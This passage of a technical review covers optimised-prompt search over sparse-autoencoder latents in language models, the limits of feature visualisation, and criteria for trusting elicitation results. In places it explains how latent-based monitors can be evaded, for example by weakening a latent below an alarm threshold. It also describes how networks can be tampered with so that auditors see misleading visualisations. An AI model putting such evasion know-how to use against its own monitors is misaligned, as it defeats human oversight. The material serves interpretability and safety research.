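Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is the target latent's value, and the sum covers every latent in the SAE. The expression rises as the target's value increases relative to the others. Li and colleagues apparently used pre-activations, since they report ranks as low as 91,044th, and most latents would tie at zero after the threshold. Using pre-activations also gives inactive latents a gradient, which they would otherwise lack.

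An adapted GCG shortlisted 300 tokens for the chosen position by their gradient estimates and tested 100 per round for ten rounds. It picked the best candidate by the target's rank among all latents and kept the current text if no candidate improved on it.

Both the loss and the rank depend on the other latents, which can mislead the search. For example, if the target stays at 1 while the strongest other latent falls from 10 to 8, the loss improves by about 2, but a JumpReLU latent is no closer to its threshold. In a TopK SAE, however, a latent becomes active by ranking above other latents.

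For a text of *n* tokens, Li and colleagues ran *n* + 1 searches, one for each existing token and one that added a token at the end. They report the average success rate over all the searches.

### How often it worked

On AdvBench, with 131,000 latents at layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, the search switched on over 60% of the chosen latents and switched off about 90%. Results for the other models and datasets were similar.

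These rates are averaged over positions, so they are lower bounds on the share of latents that someone could switch on by choosing the position. A rate of 60% could mean that 60% of the latents respond to an edit at any position, or that every latent responds at 60% of the positions. Each search also tested at most 1,000 tokens, or 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary. Testing the entire vocabulary is feasible when only one position is edited, and would show exactly how many latents a single token can switch on.

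The published examples include four latents that the search was meant to switch on. A rank of 1 means the latent had the highest value in the SAE.

| Text | Change | Rank before | Rank after | Rank on the second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a guide to cyberstalking | "Write" to "look" | 17,812 | 22 | 1 |
| Headline about Google shares | "bounce" to "estate" | 9,715 | 9 | 3 |
| Praise for an actor | "than" to "computer" | 8,351 | 15 | 7 |
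| Sentence about archives | a dash to a fragment of code | 9,722 | 7 | 1 |

Some of these activations may be correct. The latent that responded to "estate" also responds to a headline about baseball owners seeking a stadium deal, so perhaps it represents property. The latent that responded to "look" also responds to a question about how watches work. The examples don't include descriptions of the latents, so it is hard to tell whether the SAE misrepresented the edited text or correctly represented the new word.

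Single-token changes could switch latents off even on their top dataset examples. One latent responds to verbs such as "hurled" and "fled", and its top example describes a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled", which was unchanged.

### Whether the model's own reading changed

Li and colleagues checked whether the edits had changed the content of the model's activations or only which SAE latents they activated. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear probe on the activations to detect a broad topic, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a headline was about business. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 edited texts per probe, the share of texts where the probe missed the topic rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. For harmful prompts in Gemma 2 9B, the increase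 was 0.8 points.

The model therefore still represented the original topic in most cases. But a probe for one broad topic is a coarse test. The headline about Google is still about business when "bounce" becomes "estate", even if the model now also represents property. A probe for the second text's topic, or for the inserted word's meaning, would also have been useful.

GPT-4.1-mini also wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. None of these edits switched any chosen latent on or off in any of the five SAEs tested. The failure to switch latents on means little, because this test used the latents with the lowest activations on the text, which the gradient-based search could not switch on either. The failure to switch latents off is more informative, because it suggests that the strongest latents stay on under ordinary rewording and that switching them off takes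 a specially chosen token.

Weaker latents are less stable. After a synonym replacement, the overlap with the text's original set of most active latents was only 66% to 73%. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, similarly found that putting ordinary adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. Many of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers, and about 80% of those ended up close to zero instead of strongly negative. In a TopK SAE some losses are unavoidable, since a new latent can become active only if another drops out.

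### Dead latents and failed searches

In one version of the experiment, Li and colleagues targeted the five latents with the lowest activations on the original text, rather than latents known to fire on a second text. The search consistently failed to find a single-token change that switched them on. They think this is most likely because the latents were dead.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways for a latent to be dead. Its pre-activation may be negative on every input or, in a TopK SAE, positive but never among the *k* highest. Either way, the latent outputs 0 for every prompt. A live latent also outputs 0 for every prompt tested if the search misses the few texts that activate it. The activation's gradient is 0 in both cases, so the search results alone don't show whether a latent is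 dead.

Dead latents may not explain the failures. *Jumping Ahead* reports few dead latents in JumpReLU SAEs of the same width for the same model, Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31. It counts latents as dead if they fire on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, although most latents were dead in many SAEs for protein and vision models.

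The way Li and colleagues chose the five latents affects how likely a single-token change is to switch them on. If they picked the five lowest pre-activations out of 131,000, all five could be dead even if only 1% of the SAE's latents (about 1,300) were. The five could also include live latents with pre-activations so negative that changing one token may not raise them above their thresholds. If they instead ranked the latents by their activations after the threshold, thousands would tie at zero, and most of the five would probably be live.

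The main experiment shows that a search can fail even when the target latent is not dead. Every target latent was active on the second text, so none was dead, but nearly 40% of the searches failed.

One activating text proves that a latent is live, and scanning a corpus takes less compute than other ways of looking for one. A scan that finds none is weaker evidence that the latent is dead. If a latent fires once in 10 million tokens, and we treat the tokens as independent, a scan of 3 million tokens has a 74% chance of finding no activation. The chance is 37% for 10 million tokens and 0.7% for 50 million. The small scans behind many lists of top dataset examples would usually miss such a latent. Lieberum and colleagues found that latents in wider SAEs tend to fire less often, so wider SAEs need larger scans.

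Counts of dead latents depend on the sample for the same reason. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that rare but meaningful latents often look dead within one training batch. It therefore also counts dead latents over windows of 10 to 50 million tokens. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, some latents counted as dead still fired occasionally.

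Simon and colleagues derive how the sample size affects the count at the start of training:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *N* is the number of samples, and γ compares the constant part of the model's activations with the part that varies between tokens. The formula covers latents whose pre-activations are always negative. With γ = 5 and the same SAE, it gives 20% dead latents for 100,000 samples and 15% for 10 million.

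When no activating text is known, the pre-activation gives further evidence about whether the latent is dead. If the threshold is 2 and a search raises the pre-activation from −8 to 1.9, the latent is probably live and the search nearly succeeded. If dozens of searches from varied starts never get above −7, the latent is more likely to be dead.

In rare cases, the SAE's weights can prove that a latent is dead. The product *w* · *x* can't exceed the length of *w* times the length of *x*. If *w* has length 1, the bias is −60 and no activation vector at that layer is longer than 50, the pre-activation can't exceed −10, so the latent is certainly dead. This test won't rule out most latents, and those it doesn't rule out may still be dead.

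### How an unrelated token can contribute

Superposition offers one explanation for why unrelated words can activate a latent. Because the feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature *j* as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

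Here *h* is the activation vector, *a*<sub>j</sub> is the feature's true strength, and the *v*s are feature directions of length 1. The sum is the *interference* from other features.

Suppose feature *j* is absent, and 20 other features each have a strength of 5 and an overlap of 0.05 or −0.05 with it. Each contributes 0.25 or −0.25. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.1. If a search finds a text where all 20 contributions are positive, they add up to 5. A threshold of 3 would block the interference in nearly all ordinary texts but not in that one.

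*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes the same weakness. A model can learn negative biases that suppress small amounts of interference, but an attacker can combine many small contributions until they exceed the bias. The effect can also build up across layers, because a feature wrongly activated in one layer becomes an input to the next.

The best evidence comes from small artificial models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between class directions, and the attacks that a gradient method found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When the model had a separate dimension for every class, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

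In image classifiers, the overlaps also predicted how attacks affected the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the classifier represented ten classes in two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

These experiments involve small, continuous changes to the input, whereas replacing a token is a large jump that can also change the meaning of the text. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference alone probably doesn't explain the latents lost when they added adjectives. Interference remains a plausible cause in the one-token experiments, but nobody has isolated it. One could test for it by splitting the target's pre-activation into contributions from the other active latents, before and after the edit. Many small increases would suggest interference, while one large increase from a related latent would suggest that the new word has a relevant meaning.

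### "Reasoning" latents that respond to a few words

Switching a latent on easily can also mean that its label is wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that seem to represent reasoning because they are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. Worked solutions also contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let's break down", so a latent that responds only to such phrases would also be more active on them.

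One experiment covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and used the 100 latents in each that best separated two kinds of text. For each latent, a few of the words that most activated it were inserted into web text, for example as three single words or one three-word phrase. This requires no gradients, and it made 45% to 90% of the latents significantly more active, depending on the combination.

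These percentages include small effects. Ma and colleagues measured the change in average activation in standard deviations, and any increase of at least 0.2 could count. In the combination where 45% of latents counted, 23 of the 100 latents had a large effect (at least 0.8), 6 had a medium one and 16 had a small one. Across the 14 combinations in the main results, 23% to 66% of latents had a large effect.

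The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, the model generated a hypothesis about what activates it, wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning texts to remove the activation. It had up to ten rounds to find three working examples of each kind. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

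That definition is strict because it requires a latent to stay stable under any paraphrase that preserves the reasoning. A latent with an undisputed meaning might fail a similar test, so running the procedure on a few such latents would show how informative a failure is. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents, since a model could spread its reasoning over many.

### Active is not the same as strongly active

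Li and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a success. If a latent has a threshold of 2 and its top dataset example reaches 40, a prompt that barely activates it has an activation ratio of 0.05. In the comparison of searches on 486 latents, the goal was a ratio of at least 1. A one-token success rate of 60% therefore doesn't show that GCG would find a latent's strongest inputs, or even match its top dataset example.

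In all four switching-on examples in the table, the latent ranked lower on the edited text than on the text that normally activates it. This suggests that the edits produced weaker responses, although ranks don't give the activation itself. Ma and colleagues used a stricter threshold for Gemini's texts without reasoning, which had to reach at least half of the latent's highest activation on the reasoning samples. The link that Cardoso and colleagues found between high activation and readable prompts was clearest above a ratio of 1, so it provides little evidence about a latent that has only just become active.

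How much this matters for monitoring depends on the alarm's threshold. If any activation triggers the alarm, one odd token can cause a false alarm. Many of the latents that Li and colleagues switched on would probably stay below a threshold of half the dataset maximum, but that threshold would also make it easier to evade detection, since an attacker would only have to weaken a latent instead of switching it off.

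## What optimised inputs show about ordinary behaviour

Changing one token of an unrelated text can switch on an SAE latent, so a text that activates a latent may look nothing like the texts that normally do. A better search doesn't remove this problem, because even the prompt with the highest possible activation could be unlike anything the latent responds to in ordinary use. The problem is hard to study in language models because a prompt may be misleading only because the search stopped too early. In image networks, optimisation usually produces much higher activations than photographs do, so researchers can study the results of a successful search.

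### Feature visualisation

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with an image of random noise and use gradient ascent to make it activate a chosen unit. Without restrictions, this produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. One remedy is to shift, rotate or scale the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that survive these changes. A stronger remedy is to search only among images from a generator trained on real pictures. The results look realistic, but it may be unclear what came from the network being studied and what came from the generator. EPO's fluency penalty involves a similar compromise.

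Olah and colleagues argue, as Cardoso and colleagues do for text, that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from what merely accompanies them. But one of their examples shows how a single optimised image can mislead. The image for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimised several images at once and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

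### A unit with two kinds of behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit whose optimised image has nothing to do with its response to photographs. They started with Inception-V1, an image classifier, and took two of its units, one for doughnuts (*D*) and one for feathers (*F*). They then trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during optimisation. Three more units combine these signals:

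$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

Each letter stands for a unit's activation, and *k* is a constant at least as large as any activation of *D* or *F*. With *k* = 100, the circuit could behave as follows:

| Input | *D* | *F* | *E* | *B* | *C* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 2 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
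| Optimised image of a doughnut | 60 | 3 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

*A* copies the feather unit on photographs but copies the doughnut unit, *D*, during optimisation, so the search produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues could also make the search produce the *Mona Lisa* by replacing *D* with a filter that contained that picture.

The trick works because optimisation starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph along the way. The classifier was right on 99.49% of test images. Adding such a circuit to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

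A second method needs no classifier. The researchers gave units in ResNet-50, another image network, an extra response that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range seen on photographs. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same optimised image, while the network's accuracy didn't change. This method is more relevant to text, because a prompt with an activation ratio above 1 is also outside the range seen in the corpus, so the corpus contains no evidence about what drives the latent at that level.

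Geirhos and colleagues present both methods as proofs of concept. They show that the optimised image can be completely unrelated to ordinary behaviour, but only after someone has tampered with the network.

### Manipulation by fine-tuning

An inspector could discover the extra units by examining the network's architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid this by changing only the weights. The attacker has to know roughly where optimisation starts. Fine-tuning then reshapes the unit's response between that region and a target image *q*<sub>t</sub>, so that the gradient at any point *q* on the way is

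$$\nabla f(q) = \gamma\,(q_t - q)$$

With a step size of ε, each step covers a fraction εγ of the remaining distance. If εγ is 0.1, about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second term in the training loss keeps the activations on ordinary images close to their original values.

Bareeva and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a weapons detector that they had trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. An auditor who visualised the direction for assault rifles in the original model would see a rifle and could discover the flaw. After they manipulated the model, the auditor would see a penguin instead. The direction still separated rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector's accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

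The top dataset examples revealed the manipulation. About 91 of the 100 photographs that most activated the rifle direction were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a penguin. The evidence was less clear for a ResNet-50 unit for wolf spiders, which the researchers had altered to produce a Dalmatian. About 72 of the top 100 photographs stayed the same, but the new top example was a Dalmatian.

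Tampering with a model can also make dataset examples misleading. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to change which images seem to explain a unit, including images selected from a dataset. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) extends this method to circuits, the groups of connected units that researchers use to explain how a network computes something.

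### How untampered networks process optimised images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a similar separation occurs without tampering by comparing the activations that optimised images and photographs cause in each layer of the original Inception-V1. They used units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat". If the optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats.

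For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations from two images and put the average on a common scale:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{optimised}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here *s*<sub>same</sub> is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, *s*<sub>different</sub> is the average between photographs of different classes, and *s*<sub>optimised</sub> is the average between optimised images and photographs of the same class. If these are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the similarity is 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that an optimised image of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat as much as two photographs of cats resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles the photograph no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

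The experiment covered ten random classes with ten optimised images each. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

One method, tested on the last layer of one network, is not enough to support that conclusion. An optimised image could contain the features that matter for recognising a cat but lack the usual background, pose and lighting. It would then differ from photographs in many units without being misleading about the class. But similarity was also low in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects, and this is harder to dismiss as a difference in style.

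To check whether the low similarity arose simply because optimised images are unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation with two other collections of photographs, including one whose classes are all absent from the network's training data. Within each collection, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers.

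This control is weaker than it looks because it compares unusual photographs with other unusual photographs. Two sketches of cats might activate many of the same units even if neither resembles a photograph of a cat. Comparing cat sketches with cat photographs would better show how much similarity to expect from an unusual picture that has not been optimised.

One response to the problem is to optimise images so that they cause more natural activations. *VITAL* (2025) describes a method that matches the distribution of activations in earlier layers to that of real images, instead of only maximising one unit. Such images should do better on a check that compares activations layer by layer, but partly because the method optimises something close to what the check measures. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an image explains the unit correctly. Geirhos and colleagues give the example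 of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the check but could wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even to a perfect search. Suppose a researcher knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. Predicting the midpoint of the two values for any other input is never wrong by more than half the range, and for a general neural network, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

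The proof constructs two functions that the researcher can't tell apart. The input *x* runs from 0 to 1, and both functions have their lowest activation (0) at *x* = 0 and their highest (1) at *x* = 1. The first stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 by *x* = 0.5 and stays there. At *x* = 0.5, the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A small neural network can compute either function.

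Knowing more about the function helps only in simple cases:

| What the researcher knows about the function | Can the two extremes guarantee a good prediction? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, or never changes direction | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No, although the unavoidable error may be a quarter of the range instead of half |
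| Its steepness has a known limit | Only whether the activation is nearer the top or bottom, and only if the limit is low |
| It is linear with several inputs | Not in general |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes, exactly |

The theorem is about guarantees, which a single badly predicted input can break, so it doesn't show how often units in real networks are that unpredictable. Geirhos and colleagues describe experiments in which participants saw optimised images for a unit, then picked which of two photographs activated it strongly. Participants did better than chance, but natural examples helped them more than optimised images did. The task was fairly easy because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

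Top dataset examples are limited evidence for the same reason. Two units can respond most strongly to the same five or ten photographs and still respond very differently to the rest.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

In language models, top dataset examples have a further weakness, because their apparent meaning can depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, recorded the activations of BERT's last layer on 624,712 sentences from four corpora. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of the three corpora they describe:

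| Corpus | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | They began with a date and described an event |
| Novels | Somebody took out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie |

A researcher with only the Quora questions would probably have labelled it a neuron for song titles.

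To measure how common this is, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons but for only 14% of the random selections, so the patterns in top examples were mostly real. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora, and random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

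Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main cause is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, with similar sentences close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction then tend to be close to each other and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. For example, the furthest sentences in a corpus of questions might all be about songs because song questions form a cluster at the edge of that corpus's region.

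Some directions had a more general meaning. The researchers checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora.

Comparing activation values can help decide between conflicting patterns. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the remaining 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the second, so the second corpus showed only what the neuron does at lower activations. A search that isn't tied to a corpus might find a pattern that activates the neuron even more strongly, but it could be a new pattern that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

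These results are for neurons and random directions in an older model, using one vector per sentence. SAE latents may be less prone to the illusion, since their training favours units active on few texts. But one latent seemed to represent recent celebrities until a search found historical figures, which suggests that SAE latents are not immune. The experiment would be easy to repeat with them.

### How much of this applies to language models

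The theorem's basic argument applies to text with little change. Two latents can share the prompts that activate them most and least but respond differently to all other text, so even a search that tested every possible prompt and returned only the extremes would not show how the latents ordinarily behave.

The evidence on processing is more mixed. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human and machine-made prompts for factual tasks, such as naming the continent where a place is located. One machine-made prompt was "Antarctica" followed by an equals sign and "sequelsStationrough". In OPT-1.3b, an open model, such prompts gave the right answer 46.1% of the time, compared with 28.8% for human prompts.

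The researchers measured how much the MLP neurons activated by two prompts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. This resembles the result for images, but one of the three prompt types consisted of free vectors that match no real tokens, and these differed most from human prompts. The overlap between types tended to be higher in the larger of the two models tested.

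In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find replacements for natural prompts on 17 open models. Simple classifiers could distinguish optimised from natural prompts using the activations of a few neurons. But switching off the neurons whose activations differed most had similar effects on both kinds of prompt in most layers, so the optimised prompts don't seem to depend on a separate mechanism.

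Some of those traces may come from tokens that do very little. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) reports that 73.2% of its ten-token GCG prompts for Pythia-6.9B could be shortened without changing the model's continuation. Many of the remaining tokens could be replaced with unrelated ones that worked equally well. Others seemed to carry meaning, and "Tehran", for instance, could be replaced with "Iran". The last token was almost impossible to replace and usually led naturally into the continuation. The researchers found similar effects when they altered natural text.

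A prompt can produce very different activations from ordinary text even when its few important words work in the usual way. The "example" neuron fits this, since its strongest prompts combined strange text with recognisable ways of introducing an example. Removing the unimportant tokens before comparing activations would give a fairer test.

All three studies optimised prompts for the model's output, not for a latent, and apparently nobody has run the layer-by-layer check on SAE latents. One could compare the latents active in earlier layers on an optimised prompt with those active on the top dataset examples. The results would be harder to interpret than for images, because an SAE latent has no official class label and its dataset examples may be misleading.

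It is also unclear how well the manipulations would work on text. A fooling circuit needs to recognise optimised inputs. The classifiers that Melamed and colleagues trained suggest that this is possible for GCG prompts, but fluent prompts would probably be harder to recognise. Gradient Slingshots relies on a smooth path of small steps, whereas GCG jumps between tokens and BEAST doesn't use the gradient at all. An attacker might still fine-tune a latent to respond to a decoy phrase, and to respond more weakly to parts of the phrase so that the search is guided towards it.

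Olah and colleagues attribute part of the noise in images optimised without constraints to the way image networks skip and pool pixels, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Language models don't process text in that way, so their strange prompts need a different explanation.

### When an unusual input is useful

These objections matter most to someone who wants to know what a latent does on normal text. A safety tester may instead want to know whether anything other than the expected texts can activate it. One gibberish string is enough to show that something can, even if that string can't be used to predict other activations. Graham and colleagues note that GCG has been effective at bringing out behaviour that otherwise stays dormant.

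A strange prompt may activate the latent while leaving the rest of the model in an unusual state, so the behaviour that normally follows may not occur. To find out whether it occurs for a given prompt, the tester still has to run the model on that prompt and read the output.

The fooling circuit also remains a problem for this use. The optimised doughnut is a real trigger for unit *A*, but photographs of feathers also activate the unit, and a tester who stopped at the doughnut would miss them.

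## Criteria for trusting an elicitation result

People use the text and activation value returned by a search to support claims of very different strength. Running the model once on the text can confirm that it produces that activation. It takes much more evidence to show that hardly any text could do better, that the text reveals what the latent represents, or, after a failed search, that no text activates the latent.

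| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This prompt gives this activation | One forward pass through the model and the SAE |
| This is close to the highest activation any text could reach | Repeated searches from different starts, a second kind of search, and tests on similar latents with known strong inputs |
| This prompt shows what the latent represents | Activations on new, ordinary texts, including some that narrowly miss the proposed meaning |
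| Nothing activates this latent | Many failed searches, and a measured success rate on comparable latents |

### Confirming the activation

A forward pass confirms an elicitation result only if it measures the latent's actual activation. Search programs often maximise a proxy, such as the pre-activation or the dot product with the decoder direction. To confirm a result, one should save the prompt as plain text, retokenise it, run the model, apply the SAE's encoder with its threshold, and read the activation at the token position the claim refers to.

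Some prompts fail when their text is tokenised again. If a search places the tokens "ex" and "ample" side by side, the tokeniser may join them into "example", and the model then receives a different input from the one the search scored.

The program should also reproduce the published activation for the latent's top dataset example. If it doesn't, it may be reading a different layer or position, or handling the start-of-text marker differently from the published measurement.

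### Very large activations at the start of a text

That marker matters because many models produce far longer activation vectors at the first token than elsewhere. Researchers call the extreme values in these vectors *massive activations*. They can distort an SAE reading because the pre-activation is a dot product, which grows with the vector's length. Suppose the encoder direction has length 1, ordinary vectors have length 100 and the first token's vector has length 10,000. A cosine similarity of 0.01 then adds 1 to the pre-activation at an ordinary token and 100 at the first token, although both vectors are equally poorly aligned with the encoder direction.

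*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes the first token's massive activation to its position rather than to the word itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt and pushes it towards the direction that triggers the activation. Full stops and line breaks can behave similarly.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found such readings in SAEs for Llama 3.1. A latent labelled as responding to financial information reached an activation of 156 on the start marker, and one for the word "this" reached 245. The listed maximum for these latents occurred only on the marker and could be orders of magnitude higher than their activation on ordinary tokens.

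The marker's activation can spoil a search that scores each prompt by its highest activation at any token. Later tokens can't change the marker's vector, so every prompt for the financial latent would score at least 156, and the gradient would be zero until another token exceeded that value. The marker can also distort the activation ratio. If a prompt reaches 30 and the best ordinary text reaches 40, the ratio should be 0.75, but it falls to 0.19 if the dataset maximum is the marker's 156.

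The remedy depends on the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a model's activations lies along a single dominant direction, which is high when massive activations are present:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position and special tokens | Start marker never added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 98% |
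| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | – |

Ignoring the marker's position is enough for Llama, but removing the marker from the input is not. Without the marker, the dominant direction still accounts for 91% of the variance at positions after the first, so other tokens must also have massive activations. In Qwen, massive activations occur at later positions even with the usual input. A more general check compares the vector's length at the token where the latent peaks with the median length. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median on another Qwen model, and each cutoff removed only about 0.8% of tokens in the early and middle layers.

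Their main finding is that the latents most important to a model's predictions often differ between SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds. They measured importance by how much removing each latent harmed the predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The SAEs had rebuilt the dominant direction from different sets of latents. Only about 1% of live latents belonged to these sets, so a random sample would contain few of them. But someone who searches for inputs to the "most important" latents may be interpreting accidents of one training run. Excluding latents whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with the dominant direction largely solved this problem.

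Delisle and Tan did not test prompt search, so the effect on search results is an inference. It is probably small for the benchmarks on Gemma 2 2B. The released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs exclude start, end and padding tokens, and their reconstruction error is typically only 2% to 5% higher without the dominant direction. For Gemma Scope 2, the error is about twice as high without it, so searches on those SAEs need more care. The start token is unlikely to explain the impossible score of 35.38 in ContextBench, because it would have given every text for that latent the same high score.

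A latent can respond to position without any massive activation. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, found latents in an SAE for Llama 3 8B that fired on whichever word came first. When they put another word in front, the activation moved to the new word. A search result can be tested the same way by adding a neutral sentence before the prompt. If the activation stays with the original word, its position at the start was not the cause.

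### Judging whether the activation is near the maximum

Nobody can try every prompt, so evidence about the maximum is indirect. Repeated runs provide some of it. If *n* independent runs have finished, the chance that one more run beats the best of them is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The chance that another independent run beats the best so far is 50% after one run, 14% after six and just under 5% after twenty. This chance doesn't limit the size of the improvement, so a researcher should publish all the final activations, not just the best. Final activations of 52, 51, 51, 50 and 49 from unrelated starts suggest a ceiling, while 52, 31, 28, 24 and 9 suggest that one run was lucky and another could score higher. Researchers should vary both the starting prompt and the random seed, since GCG's results differ noticeably even between runs from the same start.

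Runs can also agree closely because they share the same weakness, so it helps to try a gradient-free method such as BEAST. If BEAST reaches activations well above GCG's apparent ceiling, that ceiling was a limit of GCG, not of the latent. If both methods stop at about the same level, it becomes more plausible that the latent has a real ceiling there.

Researchers can also check whether replacing any single token improves the final prompt. ADAPT tests about 22,600 prompts in roughly 80 seconds, or 280 per second. At that rate, trying all 256,000 tokens of Gemma's vocabulary takes 15 minutes for one position and two and a half hours for a ten-token prompt. If a replacement improves the prompt, the search stopped too early, but even if none does, the search may still be stuck at a local optimum.

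Known-answer tests can measure how often the search finds a strong activation when one exists. One could choose 30 latents from the same layer, with similar density, for which a large scan has already found a strongly activating text, and then run the search without access to those texts. If it matches or beats the known activation for 27 of the 30, its result on a new latent is fairly credible. If it does so for only six, the result is little more than a lower bound on the new latent's maximum activation.

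An activation ratio also needs a stated denominator, because 1.3 times the highest activation in 3 million tokens is a weaker result than 1.3 times the highest in 500 million. For example, a researcher could write, "The best of ten runs reached 52, which is 1.3 times the top example in 4.7 million tokens of the Pile, and the median run reached 38." This doesn't establish the true maximum, but it lets readers judge how thorough the search for it has been.

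### Why EPO beats GCG in one benchmark and loses in another

The number of attempts probably explains most of a conflict between the two largest comparisons. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in ContextBench, while GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in the ADAPT benchmark. Both used Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, but almost everything else differed:

| Setting | ContextBench | ADAPT benchmark |
|---|---|---|
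| GCG searches per latent | 3, with one prompt each | 6, with one prompt each |
| EPO searches per latent | 3, with eight prompts each | 1, with six prompts |
| Steps | 150 | 50 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Activation measured at | The most active token | The last token |
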